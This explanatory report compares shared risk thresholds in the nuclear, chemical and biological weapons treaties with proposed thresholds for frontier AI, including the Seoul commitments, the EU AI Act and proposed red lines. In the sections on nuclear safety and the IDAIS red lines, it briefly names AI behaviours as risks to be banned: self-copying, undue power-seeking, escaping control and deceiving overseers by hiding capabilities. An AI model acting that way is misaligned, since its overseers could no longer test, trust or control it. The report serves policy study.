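# Shared risk thresholds in international technology governance: nuclear, chemical and biological precedents for advanced AI

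## What a shared risk threshold is and which regimes have one

A risk threshold is an agreed level of risk, quantity or capability that, once reached, changes what somebody may or must do. It is shared when several states or companies accept the same level and measure it the same way. Governments have set such thresholds for nuclear material, toxic chemicals and disease agents since the 1960s, with uneven results. No such threshold for advanced artificial intelligence yet binds both the United States and China.

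The search for a shared risk threshold for advanced AI began at the AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May 2024, which Britain and South Korea hosted six months after a first meeting at Bletchley Park in England. The summit focused on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese firms, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025, according to the news service MLex (2025), bringing the total to twenty.

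The commitments are voluntary, but their central duty is fairly exact. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, requires each company to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to check whether a model has crossed them and how close it has come. The company must also explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples of situations it would count as intolerable. If no safeguard can bring the risk back below the thresholds, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each signatory was to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris.

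The text does not specify where the thresholds should be. A company may define them by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model. Companies don't have to choose the same approach, and they have chosen differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) found that the same model can cross an OpenAI threshold for cyberattacks while staying below Google DeepMind's.

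Governments took on something looser. On 22 May ministers endorsed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) on behalf of 27 states, with the European Union beside them:

- in the Americas, the United States, Canada, Mexico and Chile;
- in Europe, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and Ukraine;
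- in Asia and the Pacific, South Korea, Japan, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand;
- in the Middle East, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates;
- in Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

The ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They also meant to define the capabilities that could pose such risks, and had "the ambition of developing proposals" in time for Paris. They did not promise to adopt any thresholds. The stronger phrase "shared risk thresholds" comes from the UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, and does not appear in the ministers' text. According to the same release, China took part in the summit in person. Its government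 did not sign, however, so it had not joined the effort to find common thresholds, even though a Chinese company had accepted a duty to set thresholds.

The Paris summit of February 2025 closed without agreed thresholds. More than a year later, in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) still found the existing definitions largely qualitative. Their example is "meaningful uplift", the usual phrase for the help a model might give someone making a biological weapon. They argue that the phrase identifies the right concern, but that nobody can enforce it consistently without a measure of how much help is meaningful.

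### Risk, hazard and three kinds of threshold

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, and a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A can of petrol is a hazard anywhere, but the risk is much larger beside a lit stove than in a locked shed because a fire is more likely. A dangerous capability in an AI model is also a hazard, and the risk it poses depends on who can use the model, what they want to do and what obstacles they face.

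The term "risk threshold" has a narrow and a wide sense. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the narrow sense, a limit on estimated risk itself. In the wide sense, a risk threshold is any agreed point that changes what people may or must do. The wide sense is better for comparing treaties because none of the three main weapons treaties specifies a probability. There are three kinds of risk threshold in this sense.

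A prohibition, or red line, bans an activity regardless of any safeguards. Airline passengers, for example, may not pack a can of petrol, however well it is sealed. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea in AI policy partly to arms control, where the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines all rest on the view that some risks call for a ban rather than careful management. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, defines red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" on certain uses and behaviours of AI. It also describes the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal in September 2025 whose signatories asked governments to agree on such lines by the end of 2026.

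A trigger threshold sets off a duty, such as declaration, inspection or stronger safeguards, without banning anything. For example, a traveller who enters the European Union with 10,000 euros or more in cash must declare it to customs, but may then carry the money onward. Customs officers cannot question everybody, so they use the figure to decide where to start, not to separate innocent sums from criminal ones.

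A tolerability limit is a maximum probability, or a maximum expected amount of harm, above which people consider a risk unacceptable. For example, Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every twenty years on average. Manufacturers can choose how to design the aircraft, but they have to show that the design meets the limit.

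Thresholds measured in the same unit can be of different kinds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews many proposals that set thresholds by the number of computing operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses such a threshold as a trigger. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and the developer takes on extra duties, including paperwork and testing. A draft treaty by the campaigner Tolga Bilge uses one as a prohibition and would forbid all development above 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

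By the same test, the Seoul commitments describe a trigger threshold, with a halt required if safeguards are inadequate. A severe risk becomes intolerable only if the company has not adequately mitigated it, so a company with good enough safeguards may continue, which a prohibition would not allow. Judging whether safeguards are good enough requires a standard, and the natural one is a tolerability limit, which sets how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place. Koessler and colleagues found no clear limits of this sort when they examined companies' policies in 2024, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still described capability thresholds as the usual practice in the industry. Most signatories have therefore not stated the level below which they promised to keep risk.

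Each kind of threshold requires a different measurement, and estimates of the probability that an AI model will contribute to a catastrophe are still unreliable. People therefore use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the risk. Koessler and colleagues compare three possible bases for a threshold. Training computation is easy to count, and a developer can forecast it before training begins, but it is a very imperfect guide to danger. Capability tests track the risk more closely but take more effort. Direct estimates of risk would be the best basis in principle, but they are the least reliable in practice. Koessler and colleagues recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then working out which capabilities would exceed that level, and relying mainly on capability thresholds in day-to-day decisions. They add that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide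 how much risk is acceptable.

### The three weapons treaties

The ministers at Seoul named the chemical and biological weapons treaties only to affirm that states must keep obeying them if AI makes such weapons easier to build. Whether those treaties and their nuclear counterpart also offer a model for AI thresholds depends on what each bans and who checks compliance.

States began signing the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) on 1 July 1968, and it took effect on 5 March 1970 (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *Treaty on the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (Non-Proliferation Treaty or NPT)*). Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. The five members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, count as nuclear-weapon states. They promise not to help any other state acquire nuclear weapons and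 to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons at all. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, checks that these members keep their promise by accounting for nuclear material and sending inspectors. It plans this work around a fixed amount of material called the significant quantity.

The NPT has 191 parties. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a page by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), calls it the most widely ratified agreement of its type, but *NPT Tutorial*, by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), ranks it second to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Membership figures support NTI's ranking. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Iran may also withdraw. *Парламент Ирана готов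 срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении* (Церковный, 2026), a report published on 23 November 2026 in the Russian magazine *Profil*, quotes the Iranian legislator Ebrahim Azizi as saying that parliament had registered withdrawal bills and its members had the will to pass them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in Paris in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. It has 193 parties. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt and North Korea have done neither. The same ban applies to every member. None may develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and those that held them had to destroy them. The United States, the last member with a declared stockpile, finished destroying it in July 2023. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, oversees destruction and inspects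 the civilian chemical industry. Many ordinary products are made from chemicals that could also be used in weapons, so the convention has three graded lists, called schedules, that determine what a company must declare and how closely inspectors look.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is older than the chemical treaty and has much weaker means of checking compliance. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972, entered into force on 26 March 1975 and has close to 190 parties. It was the first treaty to outlaw an entire class of weapon. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire disease agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or the equipment to deliver them. No organisation inspects members for compliance. A small support unit in Geneva helps them with paperwork and meetings. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain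 to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action.

### Nuclear safety and nuclear safeguards

Two systems of control govern civil nuclear power, and comparisons with AI draw on both. Nuclear safety deals with accidents, in which a reactor overheats, leaks or explodes even though everyone involved wants it to run well. National regulators license the plants and set the limits. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, states report to one another on their plants, but the treaty does not provide for inspectors. Nuclear safeguards are meant to detect whether a government is secretly diverting material from peaceful use to make weapons. The IAEA checks this itself, and its inspectors have to allow for the possibility that the people showing them round are lying.

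A country's success in nuclear safeguards is weak evidence of its success in nuclear safety, and vice versa. When three reactors melted down at Fukushima in March 2011, Japan's nuclear material was under full IAEA safeguards, but accounting for that material could not have kept the cooling pumps running. A government could also run a reactor safely and use its fuel to build a bomb.

Writers who want AI developers to prove a very low chance of failure before they release a model are borrowing from nuclear safety. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* makes the comparison explicit, noting that a nuclear operator has to meet the required level of safety before the plant runs, even if nobody yet knows how to design such a plant. Proposals to send inspectors into data centres draw more on nuclear safeguards. The dangers that ministers listed at Seoul include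 both safety and safeguards problems. A terrorist using a model to make a chemical weapon is roughly a problem of diversion, while a model that escapes its developer's control is more like an accident. The comparison is imperfect because the ministers also worried about models that deceive the people overseeing them, a problem that engineers testing a reactor do not face.

### Which regime has which threshold

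No regime has all three kinds of threshold at the international level. The two treaties with inspectorates combine a prohibition with trigger thresholds, which determine where inspectors look. Only civil nuclear safety has numerical thresholds for tolerable risk, and these are national. The gap is widest in biology. The ban on biological weapons is as sweeping as the chemical one, but states have never agreed on an amount or a list of agents that would require a laboratory to declare its work or admit an inspector.

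| Regime | Prohibition | Trigger threshold | Tolerability limit | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (NPT) | Yes, for all but five members | Yes, by amount of nuclear material | None | IAEA |
| Chemical weapons (CWC) | Yes, for all members | Yes, by listed chemical and amount | None | OPCW |
| Biological weapons (BWC) | Yes, for all members | None agreed | None | No inspectorate |
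| Civil nuclear safety | None | National | National | National regulators |
| Frontier AI (Seoul, 2024) | None in common; EU law bans some uses | Each company sets its own; EU law adds one | None in common | Mainly the companies themselves |

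## Deciding what the line forbids: a purpose, an object or a capability

The three weapons treaties prohibit different kinds of things. The biological and chemical conventions ban a purpose, so the same flask of toxin is lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons programme. The NPT bans an object, the nuclear explosive device, whatever its owner wants it for. In 1946 American officials proposed banning a capability. Under their plan, no country would own the mines and plants that would allow it to make a bomb, even if it had no wish to make one.

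A school worried about stabbings has a similar choice. It could punish pupils who carry something sharp in order to hurt someone, ban knives, or close the workshop where a pupil might make one. The rule about intent covers weapons its writers didn't foresee, such as a sharpened ruler, but a teacher has to establish what the pupil meant to do. A teacher can enforce the knife ban just by searching bags, but the ban doesn't cover the ruler. Closing the workshop prevents trouble at the earliest stage, but it also stops pupils from making harmless things such as stools.

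### Purpose: the biological and chemical conventions

Both conventions define a weapon by its purpose. Article I of the BWC bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful ends, such as preventing disease and protecting people against it. Article II of the CWC counts every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". This rule, called the general purpose criterion, bans any agent held for hostile purposes, whether or not it is on a list.

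The CWC lets states use toxic chemicals for four purposes: peaceful work such as farming, industry and medicine; protection against chemical attack; military uses that don't depend on poisoning anyone; and law enforcement. Police may therefore use tear gas on rioters, but an army that uses it against enemy soldiers breaks the treaty. The types and amounts of chemicals must also fit the permitted purpose. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this the principle of consistency, and it lets outsiders check the owner's stated purpose against what the owner holds. For example, a research laboratory can explain a few grams of a nerve agent far more easily than a warehouse full.

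*What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, stresses that the Chemical Weapons Convention starts from prohibition. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is held for one of four permitted purposes. Chlorine is not on the convention's lists, and industry makes more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, but it became a chemical weapon when attackers in Syria used it to gas people.

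Because the test depends on purpose, it also covers agents not yet invented. The CWC defines a toxic chemical by what it does to living things, regardless of its origin or method of production. BWC members have confirmed several times that their treaty works in the same way. The *Final Document* of one review conference, the periodic meeting at which members examine the treaty, extends Article I to agents "naturally or artificially created or altered". A committee paper at the Seventh Review Conference in 2011 applied the article to all scientific developments in the life sciences. Article I covers developing, producing and keeping biological weapons but does not mention using them, and the paper treated hostile use as "effectively a violation" as well. *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025) concludes that a pathogen designed by AI would fall under the ban with no change to the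 text.

The drawback is that an accuser has to prove intent. A laboratory growing a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine may own the same equipment as one growing it for a weapon. The BWC also bans equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes", and Switzerland, on joining, reserved the right to decide for itself which items that covered. The United States objected that an item's design would determine whether it was covered. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross, points out that few items would meet the American test. A crop sprayer, for instance, looks the same whether it holds pesticide or a biological agent.

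Bijl and colleagues describe two disputes in which this mattered. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of dropping *Thrips palmi*, an insect that destroys crops, from an aircraft. BWC members disagreed over whether insects could count as biological weapons, and Denmark and the Netherlands held that the treaty did not cover them. The definition was so broad that members could not agree on what they would have had to prove. In 2022 Russia alleged that the United States was backing biological weapons programmes in Ukraine, which other governments dismissed as disinformation. That October, according to UNODA, Russia became the first member to lodge a complaint with the Security Council under Article VI of the BWC. The Council did not adopt Russia's draft resolution.

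Bijl and colleagues propose to infer intent from conduct. Auditors would grade a laboratory from one to four on the technical risk of its work, the quality of its management, its negligence and its openness, then average the grades. A laboratory in the worst tier could face a formal investigation. Governments might tolerate a bad grade more readily than an accusation of making weapons. But a careless laboratory could get the same grade as a hostile one, as Bijl and colleagues acknowledge, and a disciplined weapons programme could score well on management and record-keeping.

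### Object: the nuclear explosive device

The NPT's restrictions cover "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", a phrase used in Article I and again in Article II, which applies to states without nuclear weapons (*Text of the NPT*, IAEA Bulletin, 1985). Including other explosive devices closed a loophole. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers were studying nuclear explosions as a way to dig canals and harbours, and the same devices could also be used as weapons. States without nuclear weapons therefore had to give up peaceful explosives too. In return, Article V promised them the benefits of any peaceful explosions at the lowest possible charge, excluding research costs, but no such service was ever set up.

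India's first nuclear test shows why the wording mattered. On 18 May 1974 India set off a device under the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan, and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. India had refused to join the NPT, so the treaty's ban did not apply. But Canada had supplied the research reactor that made the plutonium, and the United States the heavy water to run it, on India's promise to use them only for peaceful purposes. Canada had warned in 1971 that it would treat any nuclear explosion as a breach. Indian officials held that a peaceful explosion was a peaceful purpose, and the promise was worded loosely enough for them to argue this. Raja Ramanna, the physicist who led the work, admitted in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

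An NPT member could not have made India's argument, because under the treaty any nuclear explosive is a breach. The exporting countries came to apply the same rule. Canada broke off nuclear cooperation with India, and in 1975 seven exporters began meeting in London as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines, published in 1978, replaced a promise about purpose with one about an object, requiring buyers to rule out any use that would result in a nuclear explosive device.

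The disadvantage of banning an object is that the breach comes late. A state can train physicists, build enrichment plants and stockpile material without ever owning the forbidden device. William Foster, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate in July 1968 that enriching uranium for a peaceful programme under safeguards would not break the treaty, but that evidence of a purpose to acquire an explosive would point to a breach. Governments therefore still had to judge intentions for everything short of the finished device.

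### Capability: the Acheson-Lilienthal plan

Twenty-two years earlier, another group of American advisers tried to design a system in which intentions would not matter. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee on the international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company, led its board of consultants, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Acheson accepted the board's work on 16 March 1946, according to a history by Y-12, the nuclear plant at Oak Ridge.

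*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued against a treaty that would let countries run plutonium-producing reactors for power but bar them from putting the plutonium in bombs. The board wrote that no system of inspection could give reasonable security against diversion under such a treaty, and that the ban itself would encourage rivals to cheat in secret. It proposed making the activity itself illegal for every nation, whatever its reason. If only an international agency could mine uranium, for example, any other mine would be a "red light" without further evidence, and an inspector would not have to find out what the ore was for.

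The board then had to decide which activities to take away. It called an activity dangerous if that activity solved, or could solve with small alterations, one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235, and turning these into a weapon. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* sorts the main activities of the time as follows.

| Safe enough for nations and companies | Dangerous, so reserved for the international agency |
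|---|---|
| Using radioactive tracers in science and medicine | Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium |
| Running small research reactors | Enriching uranium |
| Running power reactors on "denatured" fuel, treated so that it does not readily lend itself to bombs | Running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it |
| | Research on atomic explosives |

An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would have owned and run the dangerous activities in the right-hand column and licensed the safe ones. The fuel for safe power reactors could come only from dangerous plants, which would generate about as much electricity as the safe ones. The authority would therefore have held an international monopoly over about half of all nuclear power. The board also warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed", since research might make denatured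 fuel usable in a bomb. It therefore wanted the authority to do its own research. It thought inspectors who only policed other people's work would soon know too little to recognise a new danger.

Governments never tried the plan. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present it, kept most of its content but added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Lilienthal's board had left enforcement out to avoid signalling mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. Baruch spoke at the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons themselves and destroying existing ones within months of the ban taking effect. The United States meant to keep its bombs until the control system was working, while the Soviet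 Union wanted them destroyed first. The veto may not have been why the plan failed. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, suggests that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, doubted whether an agreement was possible or even desirable.

When states negotiated the NPT in the 1960s, many already had reactors or planned to buy them, and there was no international owner to take over the dangerous work. The bargain had also become more lopsided, with five countries keeping their weapons and the others reluctant to give up a civilian industry as well. The negotiators recognised a right to peaceful nuclear energy but left largely undefined how it applied to making fuel that could also be used in a bomb. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a set of teaching materials, traces this outcome to the middle of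 the negotiations, when attention shifted to restraining the superpowers' own arsenals. Article IV, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, calls the right "inalienable". The treaty ties the right to the promise not to make weapons but does not mention enrichment, which Lilienthal's board had put on its dangerous list.

Enrichment therefore spread lawfully. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together, and Japan and Brazil later built plants of their own. The same sort of plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so governments have argued for more than twenty years over whether Iran's enrichment is a right or a step towards a weapon. Suppliers have tried to recover part of the 1946 plan by restricting sales of enrichment technology. The IAEA also keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan that countries can choose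 to use if their normal supply fails, so that fewer of them have a reason to enrich.

Lilienthal's board was nevertheless too pessimistic about inspection. Of the states that joined the NPT without nuclear weapons, only North Korea has tested one. A capability ban would have given an earlier and clearer warning in that case, but the great powers accepted only the weaker treaty.

### How the AI proposals compare

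The European Union already has a prohibition in force. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, covers practices that the EU considers an unacceptable risk. As adopted in 2024, it bans:

- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques in ways that cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty with the same result;
- scoring people by their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment;
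- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone;
- building face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately;
- reading emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting people by biometric data to infer such things as race, religion or political opinions;
- live face recognition by police in public places, with listed exceptions.

Most of these are bans on use. Software that infers distress from a face may be lawful in a clinic and unlawful in a classroom. The drafters made intent less of an obstacle by covering manipulation that has "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so a regulator can rely on the result. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5 is good evidence that legislators can ban uses of AI and attach penalties.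 However, it is a poor guide to the dangers that worried ministers at Seoul, because it contains no prohibition covering biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and the act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. The CWC also forbids any toxic chemical that does not fit an exception, whereas Article 5 covers an AI practice only if legislators have listed it.

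Scientists from China and the West took a different approach in Beijing in March 2024, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that no AI system should:

- be able to make copies of itself, or upgrade itself, unless people explicitly agree to it and help;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
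- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical convention;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross the other lines.

Three of the five lines use the words "be able to", so they ban a capability. A model that had the capability would break them even if it were still in the laboratory and had hurt nobody. The line on deception protects the other four, because a test can't show what a model is able to do if the model can hide its abilities. The scientists wanted governments to register models above a certain level of computation or capability, and to admit AI products only from countries whose rules had passed an international audit. They also placed the burden of proof on developers.

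The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the public appeal of September 2025, is broader and less specific. More than 300 prominent people, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes, and more than 90 organisations have signed it. Besides its end-of-2026 deadline, it calls for robust enforcement. Its text does not set any particular line, but the organisers give examples in a list of questions and answers. They divide the examples into uses of AI, such as giving it the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and behaviours of AI systems, such as copying themselves.

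The Future Society, a non-profit that helps run the campaign, continued the search at the Athens Roundtable, a meeting in London on 4 December 2025. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (The Future Society, 2025) sets out what 76 experts from 16 countries discussed there. The lines in it won notable support, but the group as a whole did not endorse them. The table sorts some of the proposals by what they forbid.

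| Proposed line | What it forbids | What a checker would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| No tracking people for their political beliefs (The Future Society) | A purpose | Why an agency is watching someone |
| No AI with authority to launch nuclear weapons (*Global Call for AI Red Lines*) | A use, whatever the reason | Whether a person really makes the decision |
| No system that updates its own internal settings while in use (The Future Society) | An object, defined by its design | Whether the system has that feature |
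| No AI able to copy itself without approval (IDAIS) | A capability | What the model can do, even if it hides it |
| No substantial help with designing weapons of mass destruction (IDAIS) | A capability | How much help is substantial |

A test based only on purpose would allow almost every advanced model, because developers usually want to sell a useful product. The danger comes from customers with other plans or from behaviour that nobody intended. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an article by members of its advisory council on AI, gives the example of a system that spies through webcams to complete a legitimate request. The spying is unacceptable even though everyone involved has a peaceful purpose. Chemical inspectors can also check a stated purpose against the quantity of a substance, but a model file looks the same whatever its owner plans to do with it. Some participants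 in London wanted regulators to reject companies' stated intentions as a justification for gathering personal data in bulk, because such claims make it too easy to sideline people's rights.

Bans on capability avoid these problems, but they face the difficulty that Lilienthal's board faced with atomic energy in 1946: the same capability can be used for good or harm. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is useful both to the people who repair the software and to the people who attack it. The board proposed putting the dangerous part of atomic energy under international ownership and opening the benefits to everyone. The organisers of the Global Call suggest a treaty, national regulators and a technical body modelled on the IAEA, so companies and states would keep the models and outsiders would check them. The nuclear record gives that arrangement some support, but IAEA inspectors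 count material that is hard to make and hide, while a thief can copy a model without removing the original.

### Whether anyone could check the lines

Critics of the Global Call complained that they could not find a red line in it. To them, a red line is a point that everyone can see being crossed and that brings a drastic response. They argued that most of the campaign's examples were general aims for regulation without such a point, and that some described things already happening, such as mass surveillance with AI. They also feared that signatories had quite different rules in mind and would quarrel once negotiators had to write one down.

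Supporters of red lines concede part of this. The members of the World Economic Forum's council want a good line to be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere, and they admit that some of their own nine examples fail this test. The ban on advice about weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, they write, because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user intends and already knows. This rule about behaviour therefore depends partly on the user's purpose. At the London meeting, participants noted that AI systems were already helping to improve other AI systems, so any limit on self-improvement would be a point on a continuum and look arbitrary. Many of them warned that red lines could become purely symbolic without technical means of verification.

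The organisers reply that they kept the appeal vague on purpose. They could not agree on wording among themselves, thought some versions would do harm, and believed that naming a specific line would have ruined the chance of broad support. They think scientists and diplomats should negotiate the exact definitions, and that a technical body could keep the details up to date outside the treaty. They also deny that being arbitrary makes a threshold bad. Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft set a maximum probability of disaster that could have been ten times higher or lower, and what matters is that everybody has to meet it.

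The weapons treaties support much of this reply. States accepted the BWC and CWC even though both leave "peaceful purposes" fairly open. A number can also be useful without marking a natural boundary. The analogy with aviation is weaker, since engineers can use long records of failures to estimate whether an aircraft meets the limit, and nobody has such records for AI systems that escape control. The BWC also shows the risk of agreeing on a broad ban and leaving verification for later. States tried to negotiate a verification protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001.

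The campaign's timetable left little time for that work. Its organisers hoped that governments would endorse a first set of lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026 and that a UN meeting in Geneva in July would define more. They wanted a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing states to open the way to a treaty by the end of the year. In the first six months after the launch, they held workshops in five countries, six in all, and talked with diplomats from more than twenty countries. The same six concerns came up each time, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. By early December 2026, governments had not concluded the kind of agreement the call demands. The last event on The Future Society's list of opportunities for 2026 is a G20 summit in the United States on 14 and 15 December.

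## Agreeing on common terms between rivals

Governments that negotiate a limit on a dangerous technology may still quarrel over what its terms mean, just as two neighbours who promise to make no noise late at night can quarrel if one means ten o'clock and the other means one in the morning. Governments have tried several ways to reduce this risk in the nuclear field. International inspectors compiled a reference book, and the five nuclear-weapon states negotiated a dictionary. Seismologists from both sides of the Cold War spent two decades learning to measure the same tremors in the same way. Nuclear agencies devised a numbered scale for accidents.

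### The inspectors' reference book

The IAEA published its first *Safeguards Glossary* in 1980, eight years after states began to conclude the inspection agreements that the NPT requires. It revised the book in 1987, 2001 and 2022. The latest edition has 443 numbered entries in thirteen sections, on subjects from treaties to sampling statistics. According to the foreword (IAEA, 2022), it includes only terms that are unique to safeguards or have a special meaning there. One is "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that could be enough for a bomb. More than a third of the book consists of translations of the terms into the agency's official languages and into German and Japanese.

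The glossary has no legal status, and its foreword rules out using it to settle arguments over definitions when states negotiate or interpret their inspection agreements. The agency can therefore update it without any government having to amend a treaty, as it did for the 2022 edition, when it removed terms that were not specific to safeguards and added a section on the national authorities that deal with inspectors. But a government in a dispute can reject any definition it dislikes.

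### The five powers' dictionary

The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had a harder job, because each had to agree on wording with its rivals. In 2008 a committee of the American National Academies and a group of Chinese arms-control scientists produced a Chinese-English glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms. The Academies say this work led to a glossary by the governments themselves.

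At a conference in London in 2009, the five governments known as the P5 decided to write a shared glossary of nuclear terms, according to the European Leadership Network's *Overcoming disunity* (2020), a study based partly on interviews with officials. They set up a working group in 2011, and China coordinated the drafting from 2012. The five said in a joint statement, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, that their experts had met in Beijing in September 2013 and set milestones for finishing it. They presented the first edition at the NPT's review conference in 2015.

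The P5's glossary disappointed some of the countries without nuclear weapons. It borrowed some definitions from older glossaries, including the IAEA's, and left out disarmament terms. One critic thought this was all the more insulting because the five were also questioning whether the disarmament promises they had made in 2000 and 2010 still applied. P5 officials replied that the idea came from treaty talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, where negotiators had to bring two readings of the same term closer together. They added that by adopting an old definition the five had reaffirmed it. This reply has some weight, because China, Britain and France had not been parties to the American-Soviet treaties.

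The second edition gives the critics more support. The experts held four meetings on it in 2019 and 2020, and the P5 (2021) submitted it to the next review conference. China wanted a long document to show progress, according to the European Leadership Network, while officials from other P5 countries doubted there was time to write one. Many of the entries are uncontroversial, such as the definition of a detonator as "a mechanism used to trigger an explosive device". The section on strategic policy has only three entries: declared nuclear policy, promises to help a country that faces nuclear attack, and "de-targeting", which means not aiming missiles at any country in peacetime. The English, French and Russian versions of the foreword give 60 as the number of new terms, while the Chinese version gives it as the total number of entries. The P5 (2022) also state in the foreword that the glossary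 has no legal status and commits no country to any position.

### Seismologists who measured before governments agreed

In September 1957 the United States carried out the Rainier test in Nevada, the first underground nuclear explosion that released no radioactive debris. Foreign governments could detect such a test only by the tremor it caused, and they did not know how far the tremor travelled. Console (2025), an Italian seismologist who later worked on the problem, recounts in the lecture *The GSE Story* that the US Atomic Energy Commission first put the distance at 400 kilometres. After other scientists protested, it changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres, but the new figure rested on a doubtful reading from Alaska.

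Experts from East and West met in Geneva in July 1958 to assess whether they could detect violations of a nuclear test ban. They broadly agreed that instruments would easily detect explosions in the air or the ocean. Underground tests were harder to detect because an earthquake can look like an explosion. The British delegation proposed 160 to 170 listening posts on land. At the strength of a 5-kiloton explosion (5,000 tonnes of TNT), these would correctly identify nine in ten earthquakes. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest. Soviet experts expected about 20 such cases a year and American experts up to 100, so they disagreed on how many inspections a ban would need. Governments never built the network. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

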